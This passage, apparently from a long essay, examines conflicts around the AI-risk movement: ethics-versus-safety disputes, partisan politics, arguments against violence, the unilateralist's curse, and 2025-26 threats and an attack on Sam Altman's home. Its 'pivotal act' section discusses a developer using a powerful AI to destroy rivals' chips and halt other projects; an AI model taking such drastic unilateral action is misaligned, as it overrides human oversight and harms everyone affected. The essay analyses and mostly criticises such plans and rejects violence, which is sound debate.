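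How common the hostility is depends on where one looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the two fields can deal with each other:

- *radical confrontation*, in which researchers try to discredit the other side
- *disengagement*, in which they do not discuss its positions at all
- *compartmentalised coexistence*, in which they mention its concerns without taking up the disagreements
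- *critical bridging*, in which they face the disagreements and work on shared problems anyway

The researchers collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score 3,536 of them from 1 to 4 for how far they engaged with the other field and how far they integrated its ideas. They checked 272 of the scores themselves. Papers with high engagement and low integration counted as confrontational. Of the scored papers, 95.4% were classed as disengaged, 72 as coexisting, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontational. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but confrontation was rare in both fields (1.48% against 0.34%).

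Even those 32 papers are not all sectarian. One argues that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. This directly challenges the safety field's premises and could be entirely fair. But journals and conferences filter out abuse, and the sample excludes social media and LessWrong, where most of the quarrelling happens. At least in print, the two fields mostly ignore each other, which is consistent with Roytburg and Miller's finding that most collaborations stay within one field.

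Some of the distance between AI safety and ethics researchers comes from practical and methodological obstacles rather than loyalty to a camp. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and placed less value on research with human participants. Researchers reported obstacles including shortages of time and money, unfamiliar methods, and doubts about whether those methods produce valid evidence. Most of the sample came from a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so the field is probably more divided than these answers suggest. More civility would not remove these obstacles, though it might make it easier to ask for help with an unfamiliar method.

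### The TESCREAL critique

The best-known attack on the AI-risk community from the ethics side concerns its intellectual origins. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an account of what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early form of transhumanism, singularitarians expect superhuman machines to transform the world, and cosmists hope humanity will spread through space and remake itself.

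As Silva summarises the argument, these overlapping movements inherited ideas about intelligence from the eugenicists of the early twentieth century. They promise a paradise built by superhuman machines and warn of an apocalypse if the machines go wrong. Believers build the machines despite this fear because each wants to be the first to build them and to do it properly.

Parts of this argument are ordinary intellectual history, supported by the movement's early membership. Yudkowsky, Legg and Bostrom met on a transhumanist mailing list, and several people who feared AI went on to found AI companies. Critics can also reasonably ask whose idea of a good future the movement has in mind. The argument becomes sectarian when a critic uses the movement's origins to dismiss its warning. Some people in AI ethics have claimed that all of the safety camp's concerns are rooted in eugenics. This is guilt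 by association, because whether a machine could escape human control does not depend on who first worried about it. Critics of the TESCREAL label, some of them outside the safety field, reply that it lumps together distinct ideas and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

Silva accepts the charge about eugenics but also tests a narrower claim, and states in advance which results would count against it. A language model classified 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 on safety, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Abstracts about the inner workings of neural networks seldom mention any social group, so these figures do not show that prejudice is responsible. But a field that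 claims to protect all of humanity should explain why it so rarely mentions particular groups of people, and safety researchers could accept that criticism even if they reject the charge about eugenics.

Each side therefore describes the other in hostile terms, so the AI-risk community is only partly responsible for the division and can control only its own conduct. Its members have sometimes cited the TESCREAL label as a reason to ignore everything from the ethics side, which repeats the mistake they complain of.

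### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Much of the anger between AI ethics researchers and the AI-risk community rests on the belief that they are competing for a fixed supply of attention. On this view, journalists, legislators and donors follow talk of extinction because it is more gripping than talk of biased hiring software, and so they have less time and money left for people who are being harmed now. If so, ethics researchers have good reason to treat the AI-risk community as a rival. But limited attention doesn't by itself mean that one field gains at the other's expense. The extra attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI, and alarm about one danger of a technology can make people curious about its other dangers.

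The sudden rise of interest in extinction in the spring of 2023 gave researchers a chance to look for the effect:

- *Policy.* President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it comprehensive. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November points the other way, since three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.
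- *Searches.* Google searches for most ethics organisations and researchers held steady or rose. A statistical model of the searches linked a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk to a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the model assumed that no hidden factor was driving both kinds of search.
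- *Followers.* Well-known ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- *Money.* The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.
- *A parallel.* Climate change has not made other environmental causes disappear, although some conservationists do complain that it absorbs all the attention.

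None of these is strong evidence alone. They also cover only a few months, and foundations often decide on grants long before they announce them. Still, interest in present harms did not collapse quickly.

The evidence about the public is clearer. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction distract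 the public from harms such as discrimination. The experiments did not test whether such warnings affect how legislators divide their limited time or how foundations divide their limited money.

Crowding out might be visible in research. Silva found that safety's share of accepted conference papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking that of ethics. But the total number of papers nearly tripled, so safety could grow without displacing other work. The three ethics conferences in the sample accepted 138 papers in 2020, when one of them did not take place, and 459 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.3%. Ethics has lost its lead over safety, which may matter for its influence on governments, but these numbers do not show it shrinking.

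The belief that attention is in fixed supply may do more damage than the competition for it. The belief gives each side a reason to attack the other's proposals, even those that would benefit both. Members of the safety camp encourage it whenever they say that nothing else matters compared with extinction.

### The quarrel with AI developers

The community's relations with the companies building advanced AI have worsened more recently, and the same division exists within the community. Tegmark has written that people who identify with AI safety increasingly fall into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". A poster who shared Tegmark's remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, concluded that most of the money and influence in effective altruism was on the wrong side of history. The poster no longer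 identified as an effective altruist for that reason.

Tegmark's division describes a real disagreement about strategy. It fits some people badly, such as a researcher who would vote for a halt but takes a job at Anthropic because she doesn't expect one. The phrase "the wrong side of history" goes further, since it implies that the question is settled and that she is either a dupe or a collaborator. The poster did ask for counterexamples.

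A 2026 LessWrong post, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, sets out how such talk could raise the risk it is meant to reduce. Its author describes a path from enmity to conflict to catastrophe:

1. A speaker tells two powerful groups, or the public, that the groups are enemies. The speaker may sincerely believe it.
2. Each group becomes more confident that the other is acting in bad faith.
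3. Each therefore puts less effort into finding an arrangement that would suit both.
4. Groups that expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to try, and advanced AI gives them the means.

The argument has the structure of a familiar problem in game theory. Suppose two groups each choose whether to cooperate or to arm. Cooperating is worth 10 to each if both do it, and 0 to a group that does it alone. Arming is worth 6 whatever the other group does. A group that thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p* expects 10*p* from cooperating, so it cooperates only if *p* is above 60%. If both start at 70%, they cooperate. Neither wants a fight, but if a widely read post then lowers both estimates to 50%, they both arm and each gets 6 instead of 10.

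The author's public example is a message from Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, claiming that the leaders of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The author did not believe the claim, but was more troubled that almost nobody had asked whether making it was wise. The author suggests that bystanders point out when a remark promotes enmity, without threatening the person who made it. The author thinks that some activists are increasing the risk of extinction, but claims in the post only that such harm is possible, and accepts that the benefits of open discussion might outweigh it.

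Commenters replied that enmity is often one-sided, and that a group already being treated as an enemy is better off knowing. This holds in the invented game, where a group whose opponent has already decided to arm gets 0 if it trusts the opponent and 6 if it believes the warning. One commenter read Yudkowsky's message as this kind of warning, meant to alert political leaders in general to a threat from AI companies. The post's author answered that Yudkowsky had been attacking Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the same time, which had the effect of setting the two camps against each other.

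Another objection concerned honesty. A commenter thought it obvious that Altman and Amodei are on worse terms than ordinary competitors, and pointed out that policy experts write plans that assume the two can work together. Keeping quiet to avoid spreading bad feeling leaves those experts misinformed. A reputation for not being fully honest could also damage trust in the movement more than a harsh remark would.

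These objections refute any general rule against saying that two groups are enemies. They are compatible with a narrower rule that critics should say what a person has done or is likely to do and give the evidence, without adding that the person is beyond persuasion. Commenters who disagreed about whether to call developers murderers nearly agreed on this. For example, "This company's plan could kill everyone, and it should stop" is as severe as the facts require, and an employee who hears it can still act on it.

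Nobody has shown how often hostile words from activists change what companies or governments do. Two chief executives competing for the same customers, or an official who wants control over a company's product, would know that their interests conflict without reading it on a forum. Hostile words probably matter more to people with less at stake, such as a junior engineer deciding whether to raise a concern or talk to a critic. One commenter thought that being called evil was already driving AI researchers away from the community's arguments.

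### Party politics

In the United States, sectarian framing could do the most damage by tying AI risk to one political party. Supporters of the other party would then have a reason to oppose safety laws without considering them, and any law that passed might last only until the next election. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread for *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, a post reporting the results of a Twitter poll, raised this possibility but could not tell which way a split would go. The participant suggested that left-wing populists might oppose AI over jobs and inequality, and religious conservatives out of disgust at artificial souls.

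By 2025 the American public had not split along party lines over AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in earlier surveys, so the gap had narrowed. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The declaration that both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders endorsed in 2026 fits the same pattern.

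Pew's finding is evidence against the claim that the movement's framing, or its opponents', had made worry about AI partisan by then. It is limited evidence because Pew's question covers every kind of concern, including privacy and lost jobs, and voters might divide differently over the risk of extinction.

The parties did differ over whom to trust. In another Pew survey from 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The simplest explanation is that a Republican was president, since people generally have more faith in a government run by their own party. The gap could have arisen regardless of anything the AI-risk community or the companies said. It could still divide voters over a particular safety law, depending on which party would enforce it.

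## Sabotage and violence: the arguments

People who say that AI companies may be about to kill everyone cannot avoid the question of whether force would be justified in stopping them. Members of the AI-risk community have discussed three kinds of force, which their critics often confuse:

- *A plan to stop rivals*: an organisation intends to build powerful AI first and then use it to shut down everyone else's projects.
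- *Sabotage and violence by individuals*: people without state authority attack AI projects or those who work on them.
- *Enforcement by states*: governments ban dangerous AI and uphold the ban with police and courts or, against a defiant country, with armed force.

The AI-risk community's leaders reject attacks by individuals. But some of its best-known members have defended plans to stop rivals, and some want a ban that states would enforce. Opponents cite both positions as evidence that fear of AI leads to bloodshed.

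### Plans to stop rivals

A *pivotal act* is a single drastic action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. People usually imagine a developer doing it with a powerful AI of its own. Yudkowsky's usual illustration was an AI that destroys the world's AI chips. He thought a developer could not protect the world just by being careful, because a careless one would build a dangerous system some months later. He also thought an AI weak enough to be harmless could not prevent this, because stopping every other project takes a great deal of power, and a system with that much power is not safe by default.

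In April 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people make the following argument:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
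3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepted the first claim. He would also have accepted the second if it had said "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". His rewording matters because the conclusion follows only if nobody except the first group can stop the others. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch thinks people who make the argument wrongly assume that technologists must do everything themselves, by force and at the last minute.

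He also thought that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. An organisation that held it would need staff who could tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Critch predicted several consequences:

- Other institutions would not want to work with it.
- As it grew, its staff would begin to suspect colleagues with different opinions of disloyalty.
- Once it had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.
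- Rivals would learn of the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks in order to finish first.

In a follow-up that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he added that a chief executive would also have reason to fear such employees, because people willing to break the law for the greater good might decide that their own company was the danger.

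All of these are predictions. Critch gave no example of a company that had sped up because it feared a rival's pivotal act, and he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have such plans. But he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AI companies should have them. Others joked about it, leaving their real opinion unclear.

Critch did not oppose every use of force. He wanted humanity to have some way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, provided that AI developers were not the ones planning to build that capability. He preferred that several states and companies each bring about part of the change, in what he called a pivotal process, rather than one institution bringing it about in a single act.

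Yudkowsky replied that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He argued that a network that could shut down rogue AI anywhere would have to monitor every computer in the world, and that somebody would have to coerce the countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had chosen an alarming illustration to be frank about how frightening any such plan would be.

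Other defenders of pivotal acts worried that a process that needs the consent of many governments may finish too late if a dangerous AGI is likely to appear within a few years of a safe one. They also opposed making the subject taboo. Someone who thinks a pivotal act will probably be unnecessary might still see a 10% chance that it will be humanity's only hope, and should want people to have thought about it beforehand. One critic of Critch's post complained that he would spread the fear he was warning about by writing about "intentions" as if they were sinister.

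If there is a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be needed, and a company that had planned one would then succeed half the time, the plan would save the world in 5% of cases. In the 90% of cases where no pivotal act was needed, the plan would only create mistrust and racing. It would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of catastrophe in those cases by more than about 5.6 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, and Yudkowsky would put the chance that a pivotal act is needed far above 10%.

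Distinguishing between discussing pivotal acts and planning one resolves much of the disagreement. Scholars can ask whether such an act could ever be necessary without threatening anyone, but a developer that intends to carry one out gives every competitor a reason to hurry. The defenders have a good case for open discussion, but it does not justify an AI company planning a pivotal act.

Later events also somewhat support Critch. About a year after the post appeared, one commenter revisited a prediction made at the time and conceded that governments had come marginally closer to stopping the development of more capable AI, though they still had not banned it. Yudkowsky himself now puts his hopes in an international treaty.

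### Why not violence?

Critics argue that if members of the AI-risk community believe superhuman AI is likely to kill eight billion people, they should either support violence or admit that they do not really believe in the danger. These critics reason that cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, far more than any attack would take, and that violence might frighten developers into stopping and make everyone else take the danger seriously. Some opponents call the community insincere because it is peaceful, while also warning that its claims will get somebody killed.

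The fact that a belief might lead someone to violence is not evidence against it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) mocks the idea that the laws of physics rule out any danger someone could cite to justify an attack. He published the essay in April, after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

The challenge also multiplies the benefit of violence by eight billion lives without first showing that there is a benefit. Higher stakes make a mistake about this more harmful. An attack that raised the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would cause 800,000 deaths in expectation, in addition to its immediate victims.

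*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* (2025), a LessWrong post, makes the case under 18 headings that violence would raise the risk. Most of them come down to five mechanisms:

- *Replaceable targets.* Thousands of researchers on several continents work on AI, with enormous commercial and military incentives behind them. After an attack, people and money would move to better-guarded places and the work would continue.
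- *Stigma.* Journalists would write about the victims instead of the risk, and critics could dismiss every safety argument as extremism. AI company staff would close ranks, and cautious young researchers would avoid the safety field.
- *Securitisation.* Governments would treat AI safety as a security threat instead of a matter for public debate. Companies could cancel outside audits, and employees who raised concerns would come under suspicion.
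- *Lost cooperation.* Officials would cancel meetings with safety advocates. China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would probably refuse to deal with the movement at all, and a worldwide limit on AI needs China's agreement.
- *Fear-driven acceleration.* Leaders who feared for their lives would hurry to finish, hoping that a technological lead would make them safe.

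The argument from replaceable targets is the strongest, because it depends on how the industry already works. Yudkowsky points out that if the head of a leading laboratory decided to shut it down, his employer would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. Partial success counts for more in other causes, such as climate change, where preventing one coal-fired power station leaves the world a little cooler. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of humanity. A limit on AI therefore has to hold everywhere, and only states can impose one.

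Some readers thought Yudkowsky's dismissal of local measures understated the value of delay, since a few extra months might allow legislators to agree on a law or researchers to solve a technical problem. The objection is fair, but it does not strengthen the case for violence. A lawful local measure can win allies for a wider one, whereas an attack drives them away. Even if an attack gained time, it would make agreement harder to reach in that time.

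The claim about acceleration is much weaker, since it is a guess about how a few executives would react to fear. The claim about stigma is plausible, but the post overstates it in saying that a single act would probably stigmatize the whole movement permanently. Limited survey evidence from after the Zizian shootings showed no large change in public views of effective altruism.

Yudkowsky also says that, according to statistics, non-violent movements achieve their goals more often, especially in states with functioning police. Several commenters asked to see these statistics. One commenter who had reviewed research on protest was 80% confident that violent protest does not work, but only 40% confident that it backfires. Others cited the American Revolution, or noted that former members of the Weather Underground, which bombed American buildings in the 1970s, later held good university posts.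 Someone replied that the bombers' comfortable careers do not mean their cause succeeded.

The case against violence over AI depends only on the claim that attacks by a few people could not bring about a ban that the United States and China both enforce. Violence need not always have failed for this to be true. One commenter added that violent movements give power to whoever is best at violence, who may have very different aims from the founders. This would be especially bad for a cause that depends on careful government.

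### The moral case

Violence against AI developers would be wrong even if it set AI back by a year. Thinking that people's lawful work is dangerous does not justify killing or maiming them.

Other people believe just as sincerely that delaying AI will cost lives. If a sincere belief that someone's work will cause mass death gave people a right to attack that person, those who oppose delay would have a right to attack safety researchers, and nobody on either side of an important dispute would be safe.

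Appealing to self-defence does not avoid this problem. Self-defence ordinarily covers an immediate attack that no lawful means could prevent. The danger from superhuman AI is disputed and lies in the future, and opponents of the technology are free to publish, vote, sue and lobby. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I as legitimate force against a people's own ruler, and argued that we should expect people with no recourse to defend themselves. But advocates of AI regulation do have recourse, since legislatures have debated their bills and passed some of them.

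Some members of the community think that the moral objection should always come first. Another commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* observed that a long argument that terrorism would not work makes many people uneasy, because they expect a plain statement that it is wrong. They suspect that anyone who gives a more complicated reason would support terrorism if it did work. When people on Twitter suggested this about Yudkowsky, he denied it and pointed to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. There he argued that people easily convince themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good, so they should keep to moral rules even when an exception seems justified.

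The practical argument is still needed because it may persuade someone who has already decided that the stakes outweigh ordinary morality, but it has to address what that person believes. Yudkowsky compares violence over AI to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. Readers objected that a potential attacker would not recognise their own reasoning in this comparison. The attacker thinks the target really is contributing to the danger, so the argument has to explain why removing one contributor would not reduce the danger.

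### Separate factions and silent opponents

A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* doubted that violence would do the movement much harm, because any attackers would probably belong to a separate faction that wanted to distinguish itself from the mainstream. Radical environmentalists, for example, have committed sabotage without much effect on ordinary climate campaigners.

The comparison is helpful, but climate campaigners had an advantage because the public already knew many environmental groups, and could tell them apart, by the time most people heard of the campaigners. Far fewer people can distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI, or either from a research institute. Yudkowsky also gives a reason why outsiders may blame a movement even when its leaders condemn an attack. If a condemnation were always enough to clear a movement's leaders, they could secretly send assassins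 and then disown them. Society therefore has some reason to ensure that no faction benefits from violence committed on its behalf.

A separate faction could spare moderates some of the stigma of an attack, but even if the public blamed only the attackers, most of the other harms would remain. Governments and companies could still become more secretive. A company that had been attacked would still restrict access to its staff and might still refuse outside audits.

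Another commenter complained that posts of this kind get no honest opposition, because people who support terrorism are unlikely to say so on a public forum, so nobody corrects mistakes in the case against it. The post's author agreed. The author had asked two AI systems to look for errors, and one suggested presenting the strongest argument for violence. The author decided against it, fearing that people would quote the passage out of context or take it for the author's real opinion.

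The lack of replies in favour of violence therefore does not show that every point in the post is correct. But people who oppose violence can and do criticise bad arguments against it. The commenters who questioned Yudkowsky's statistics did not have to defend an attack to do so. The moral case against violence is also less affected by this problem, because it does not depend on disputed predictions about how companies and governments would react.

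Yudkowsky thinks the people who most want to see violence are opponents of the AI-risk community. According to him, some supporters of faster AI development taunt people worried about AI for not acting on their beliefs. He tells anyone tempted by these taunts to consider why an opponent would want them to fight. One post he cited as an example turned out to be a joke that made the same point he was making.

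### The TIME article

The dispute over state force began with an article that Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a system for tracking AI chips. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war.

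Many people heard a cruder version of what he said. Futurism reported that he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", which was the website's own phrase. Others said he had called for "bombing datacenters" or even using nuclear weapons on them.

Yudkowsky calls these quotations fabricated. He had been describing how states would enforce a ban, which he thinks differs from violence by individuals. Lawful force, at its best, is predictable and avoidable because people know the rules and can stay safe by following them. They cannot protect themselves this way from an unknown number of private attackers. His organisation's draft treaty would gather the chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He hopes that clear warnings would make any attack by states unnecessary.

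He is right that the article did not call for sabotage. Someone can support a law against burglary, and accept that the police may use force against burglars, without supporting vigilantes. If accepting that kind of force counted as advocating violence, anyone who wanted any law at all would be advocating violence.

Other criticisms of the article are stronger. A country that has not signed a treaty has not broken it, and would see an air strike as an act of war, not as law enforcement. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, no war followed, but the UN Security Council condemned the attack. A strike on a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. One reader thought the proposal made sense if extinction was 99% likely without it, but put the risk below 20% and called the proposal insane on that estimate.

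State force is also not always predictable. A reader in Russia explained that some laws there are so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. Yudkowsky limits his description to well-functioning states, but a worldwide ban would also have to work in states that function poorly.

It is unclear whether the article hurt the cause. It gave opponents a slogan they were still using three years later, but a journalist raised the article at a White House press briefing. One reader showed it to four friends who did not work on AI. At least two thought it made sense to slow down or add safeguards, although one found the article overwrought. Two months after it appeared, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, so the article had not made the subject taboo, though it may have put off officials who never said so.

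A sympathetic writer said he would have made the same proposal without the two sentences that critics quoted most. Yudkowsky replies to such advice that a treaty deters only countries that know what will happen if they defy it. This is a good reason for the treaty to be explicit and for diplomats to explain it, but it is less clear that a magazine article written in a day, for readers who had mostly never heard of the danger, needed to be as explicit.

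### The unilateralist's curse

Even if 9,999 out of 10,000 people worried about AI accept the case against violence, the remaining person can still act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many people can each take an action alone, whether it happens tends to depend on the person who overrates it most. The problem arises even if everyone wants what is best for all.

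Suppose that a drastic act would do harm, and that each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it helpful and going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With 10,000 people and a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, that is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The figures are invented, but they show how quickly the danger grows with the size of the group:

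| Number of people | Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance | Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Independent thinking doesn't protect against mistaken action when each person can act alone, though it does make a majority vote more reliable. If eleven independent researchers each have a 70% chance of being right, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them is wrong and could act on the mistake.

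The curse can be severe even in a small group. In an earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagine people whose estimates of an action's value are too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

The working paper suggests that before acting, people should ask what they would conclude if they were the most optimistic member of the group. In one of its examples, members of a group of four should act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 1, rather than more than 0. Someone considering violence over AI has an even stronger reason to hesitate, because almost everyone who shares their fears has considered the same question and decided against it. That is good evidence that the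 person considering violence has made a mistake.

Calculations like this are hard to do honestly, so Bostrom and colleagues also recommend a simpler rule, "comply in action, defy in thought". People can believe what they like about an action but should leave the decision to laws and institutions.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, objects that deference of this kind would have held back much progress. Its examples include Galileo, who defied the Catholic Church, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that mavericks have often brought progress, and that universal conformity might not have made history better. This is a good argument against applying the rule to everything. But these people published an idea or rescued others from violence, and did not attack anyone. Other astronomers could have corrected Galileo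 if he had been wrong, but nobody can undo a killing. A commenter on the post suggested thinking unilaterally but acting multilaterally as a compromise.

The formula also simplifies how people behave. Members of the AI-risk community read the same essays and talk to one another, so their mistakes are not independent. For a given *p*, this makes it less likely that anyone acts, but more likely that several people act at once. Conscience or the fear of prison would also still stop most people who came to believe that violence would help. A movement can therefore lower *p* both by persuading people that violence would fail and by strengthening their moral objections to it.

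This matters because the AI-risk community has little control over *N*. It has no membership list, anyone can read its arguments, and campaigners want as many people as possible to read them. Expelling someone who talks about violence protects a group's reputation, but it may cut that person off from everyone who could change their mind.

The community has more control over what frightened newcomers hear. Whenever its writers describe the danger, they can say plainly that violence is wrong and would make things worse. One commenter asked for shorter versions of Yudkowsky's essay for this reason. Members can stop making the ambiguous jokes that worried Critch, because listeners cannot tell who means them. They can also offer people lawful things to do, since someone who believes that catastrophe is certain and politics is hopeless has fewer reasons to avoid violence. Anyone who hears a specific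 threat can tell the police.

Campaigners can discourage violence and still speak openly about the danger. Yudkowsky argues that leaders should ask their supporters to behave, and that nobody can reasonably expect much more, because any large population includes some people with serious mental illness. He is right that no movement can guarantee the conduct of every stranger who reads its work. But leaders also influence how their supporters see their opponents, and calling AI developers evil traitors to their species makes an appeal for restraint less convincing.

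Such efforts would have to continue as the movement grew. Cutting each person's chance of acting from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would lower the chance that at least one of 10,000 people acts from 63% to under 10%. If the movement then grew to 100,000 people, that chance would return to 63%.

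## Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026, and who was blamed

In November 2025 Stop AI, a protest group that favours illegal but non-violent action, warned the police that one of its founders might attack AI company employees. Five months later somebody threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a young man who had posted in the online forums of two protest groups. Some people at OpenAI and in the White House blamed the attack on people who warn that AI could cause human extinction.

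### The alarm at OpenAI's offices

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside. According to WIRED, the company had information that a man linked to Stop AI wanted to hurt its employees.

Stop AI named the man as Sam Kirchner, one of its two founders. In a public statement, it alleged that he had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced non-violence. The other member feared that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. Stop AI kept him from the money, told the police and expelled him. Members who met him on the day of the alleged assault said that he accepted responsibility and that they did not think he was an immediate danger. On the Friday morning they found his home unlocked and empty, so they warned the security teams of the leading AI companies and then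 the public. They knew of no specific threat, and the alarm at OpenAI ended without an attack.

Stop AI did about as much as a group can when it discovers a possible attacker among its members. It accepted a day of headlines linking its name to violence in order to protect people whose work it wants to end. If it had kept quiet, few outsiders would have heard of the matter unless Kirchner had hurt someone, and then its later promises of non-violence would have sounded false.

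The episode also shows a limit of expulsion. Stop AI could take away Kirchner's role and his access to its money, but it lost track of him within days. Its members could warn others only because they knew him personally and had heard what he said. Moderators of a public forum rarely know that much about their users.

### The attack on Altman's home

The device thrown at Altman's home early on 10 April 2026 set an outside gate on fire and injured nobody. The authorities say the attacker went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down (Associated Press, 2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, there.

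He faces state and federal charges. The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists state charges including attempted murder, arson of the gate, attempted arson of an occupied building and several offences involving incendiary devices. Federal prosecutors added attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The explosives charge alone carries five to 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May.

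The evidence about motive comes mainly from a document that police say he was carrying. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that in it he argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. The document allegedly ended with a letter to Altman, in which he wrote that he would take Altman's survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

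His lawyers dispute the prosecutors' portrayal of him. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that they told the court at his first appearance that he had been in an acute mental health crisis. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best". The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody.

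The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes her telling reporters that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be" and set about carrying it out. But people can pursue a delusion methodically, so careful planning does not rule out psychosis.

By July the defence had more support for its account. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported from a hearing on 8 July that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now getting care, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being. The judge set a preliminary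 hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet tested the allegations, and the law presumes him innocent.

Investigators have also asked whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were trying in June to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since she may have known nothing about his plans.

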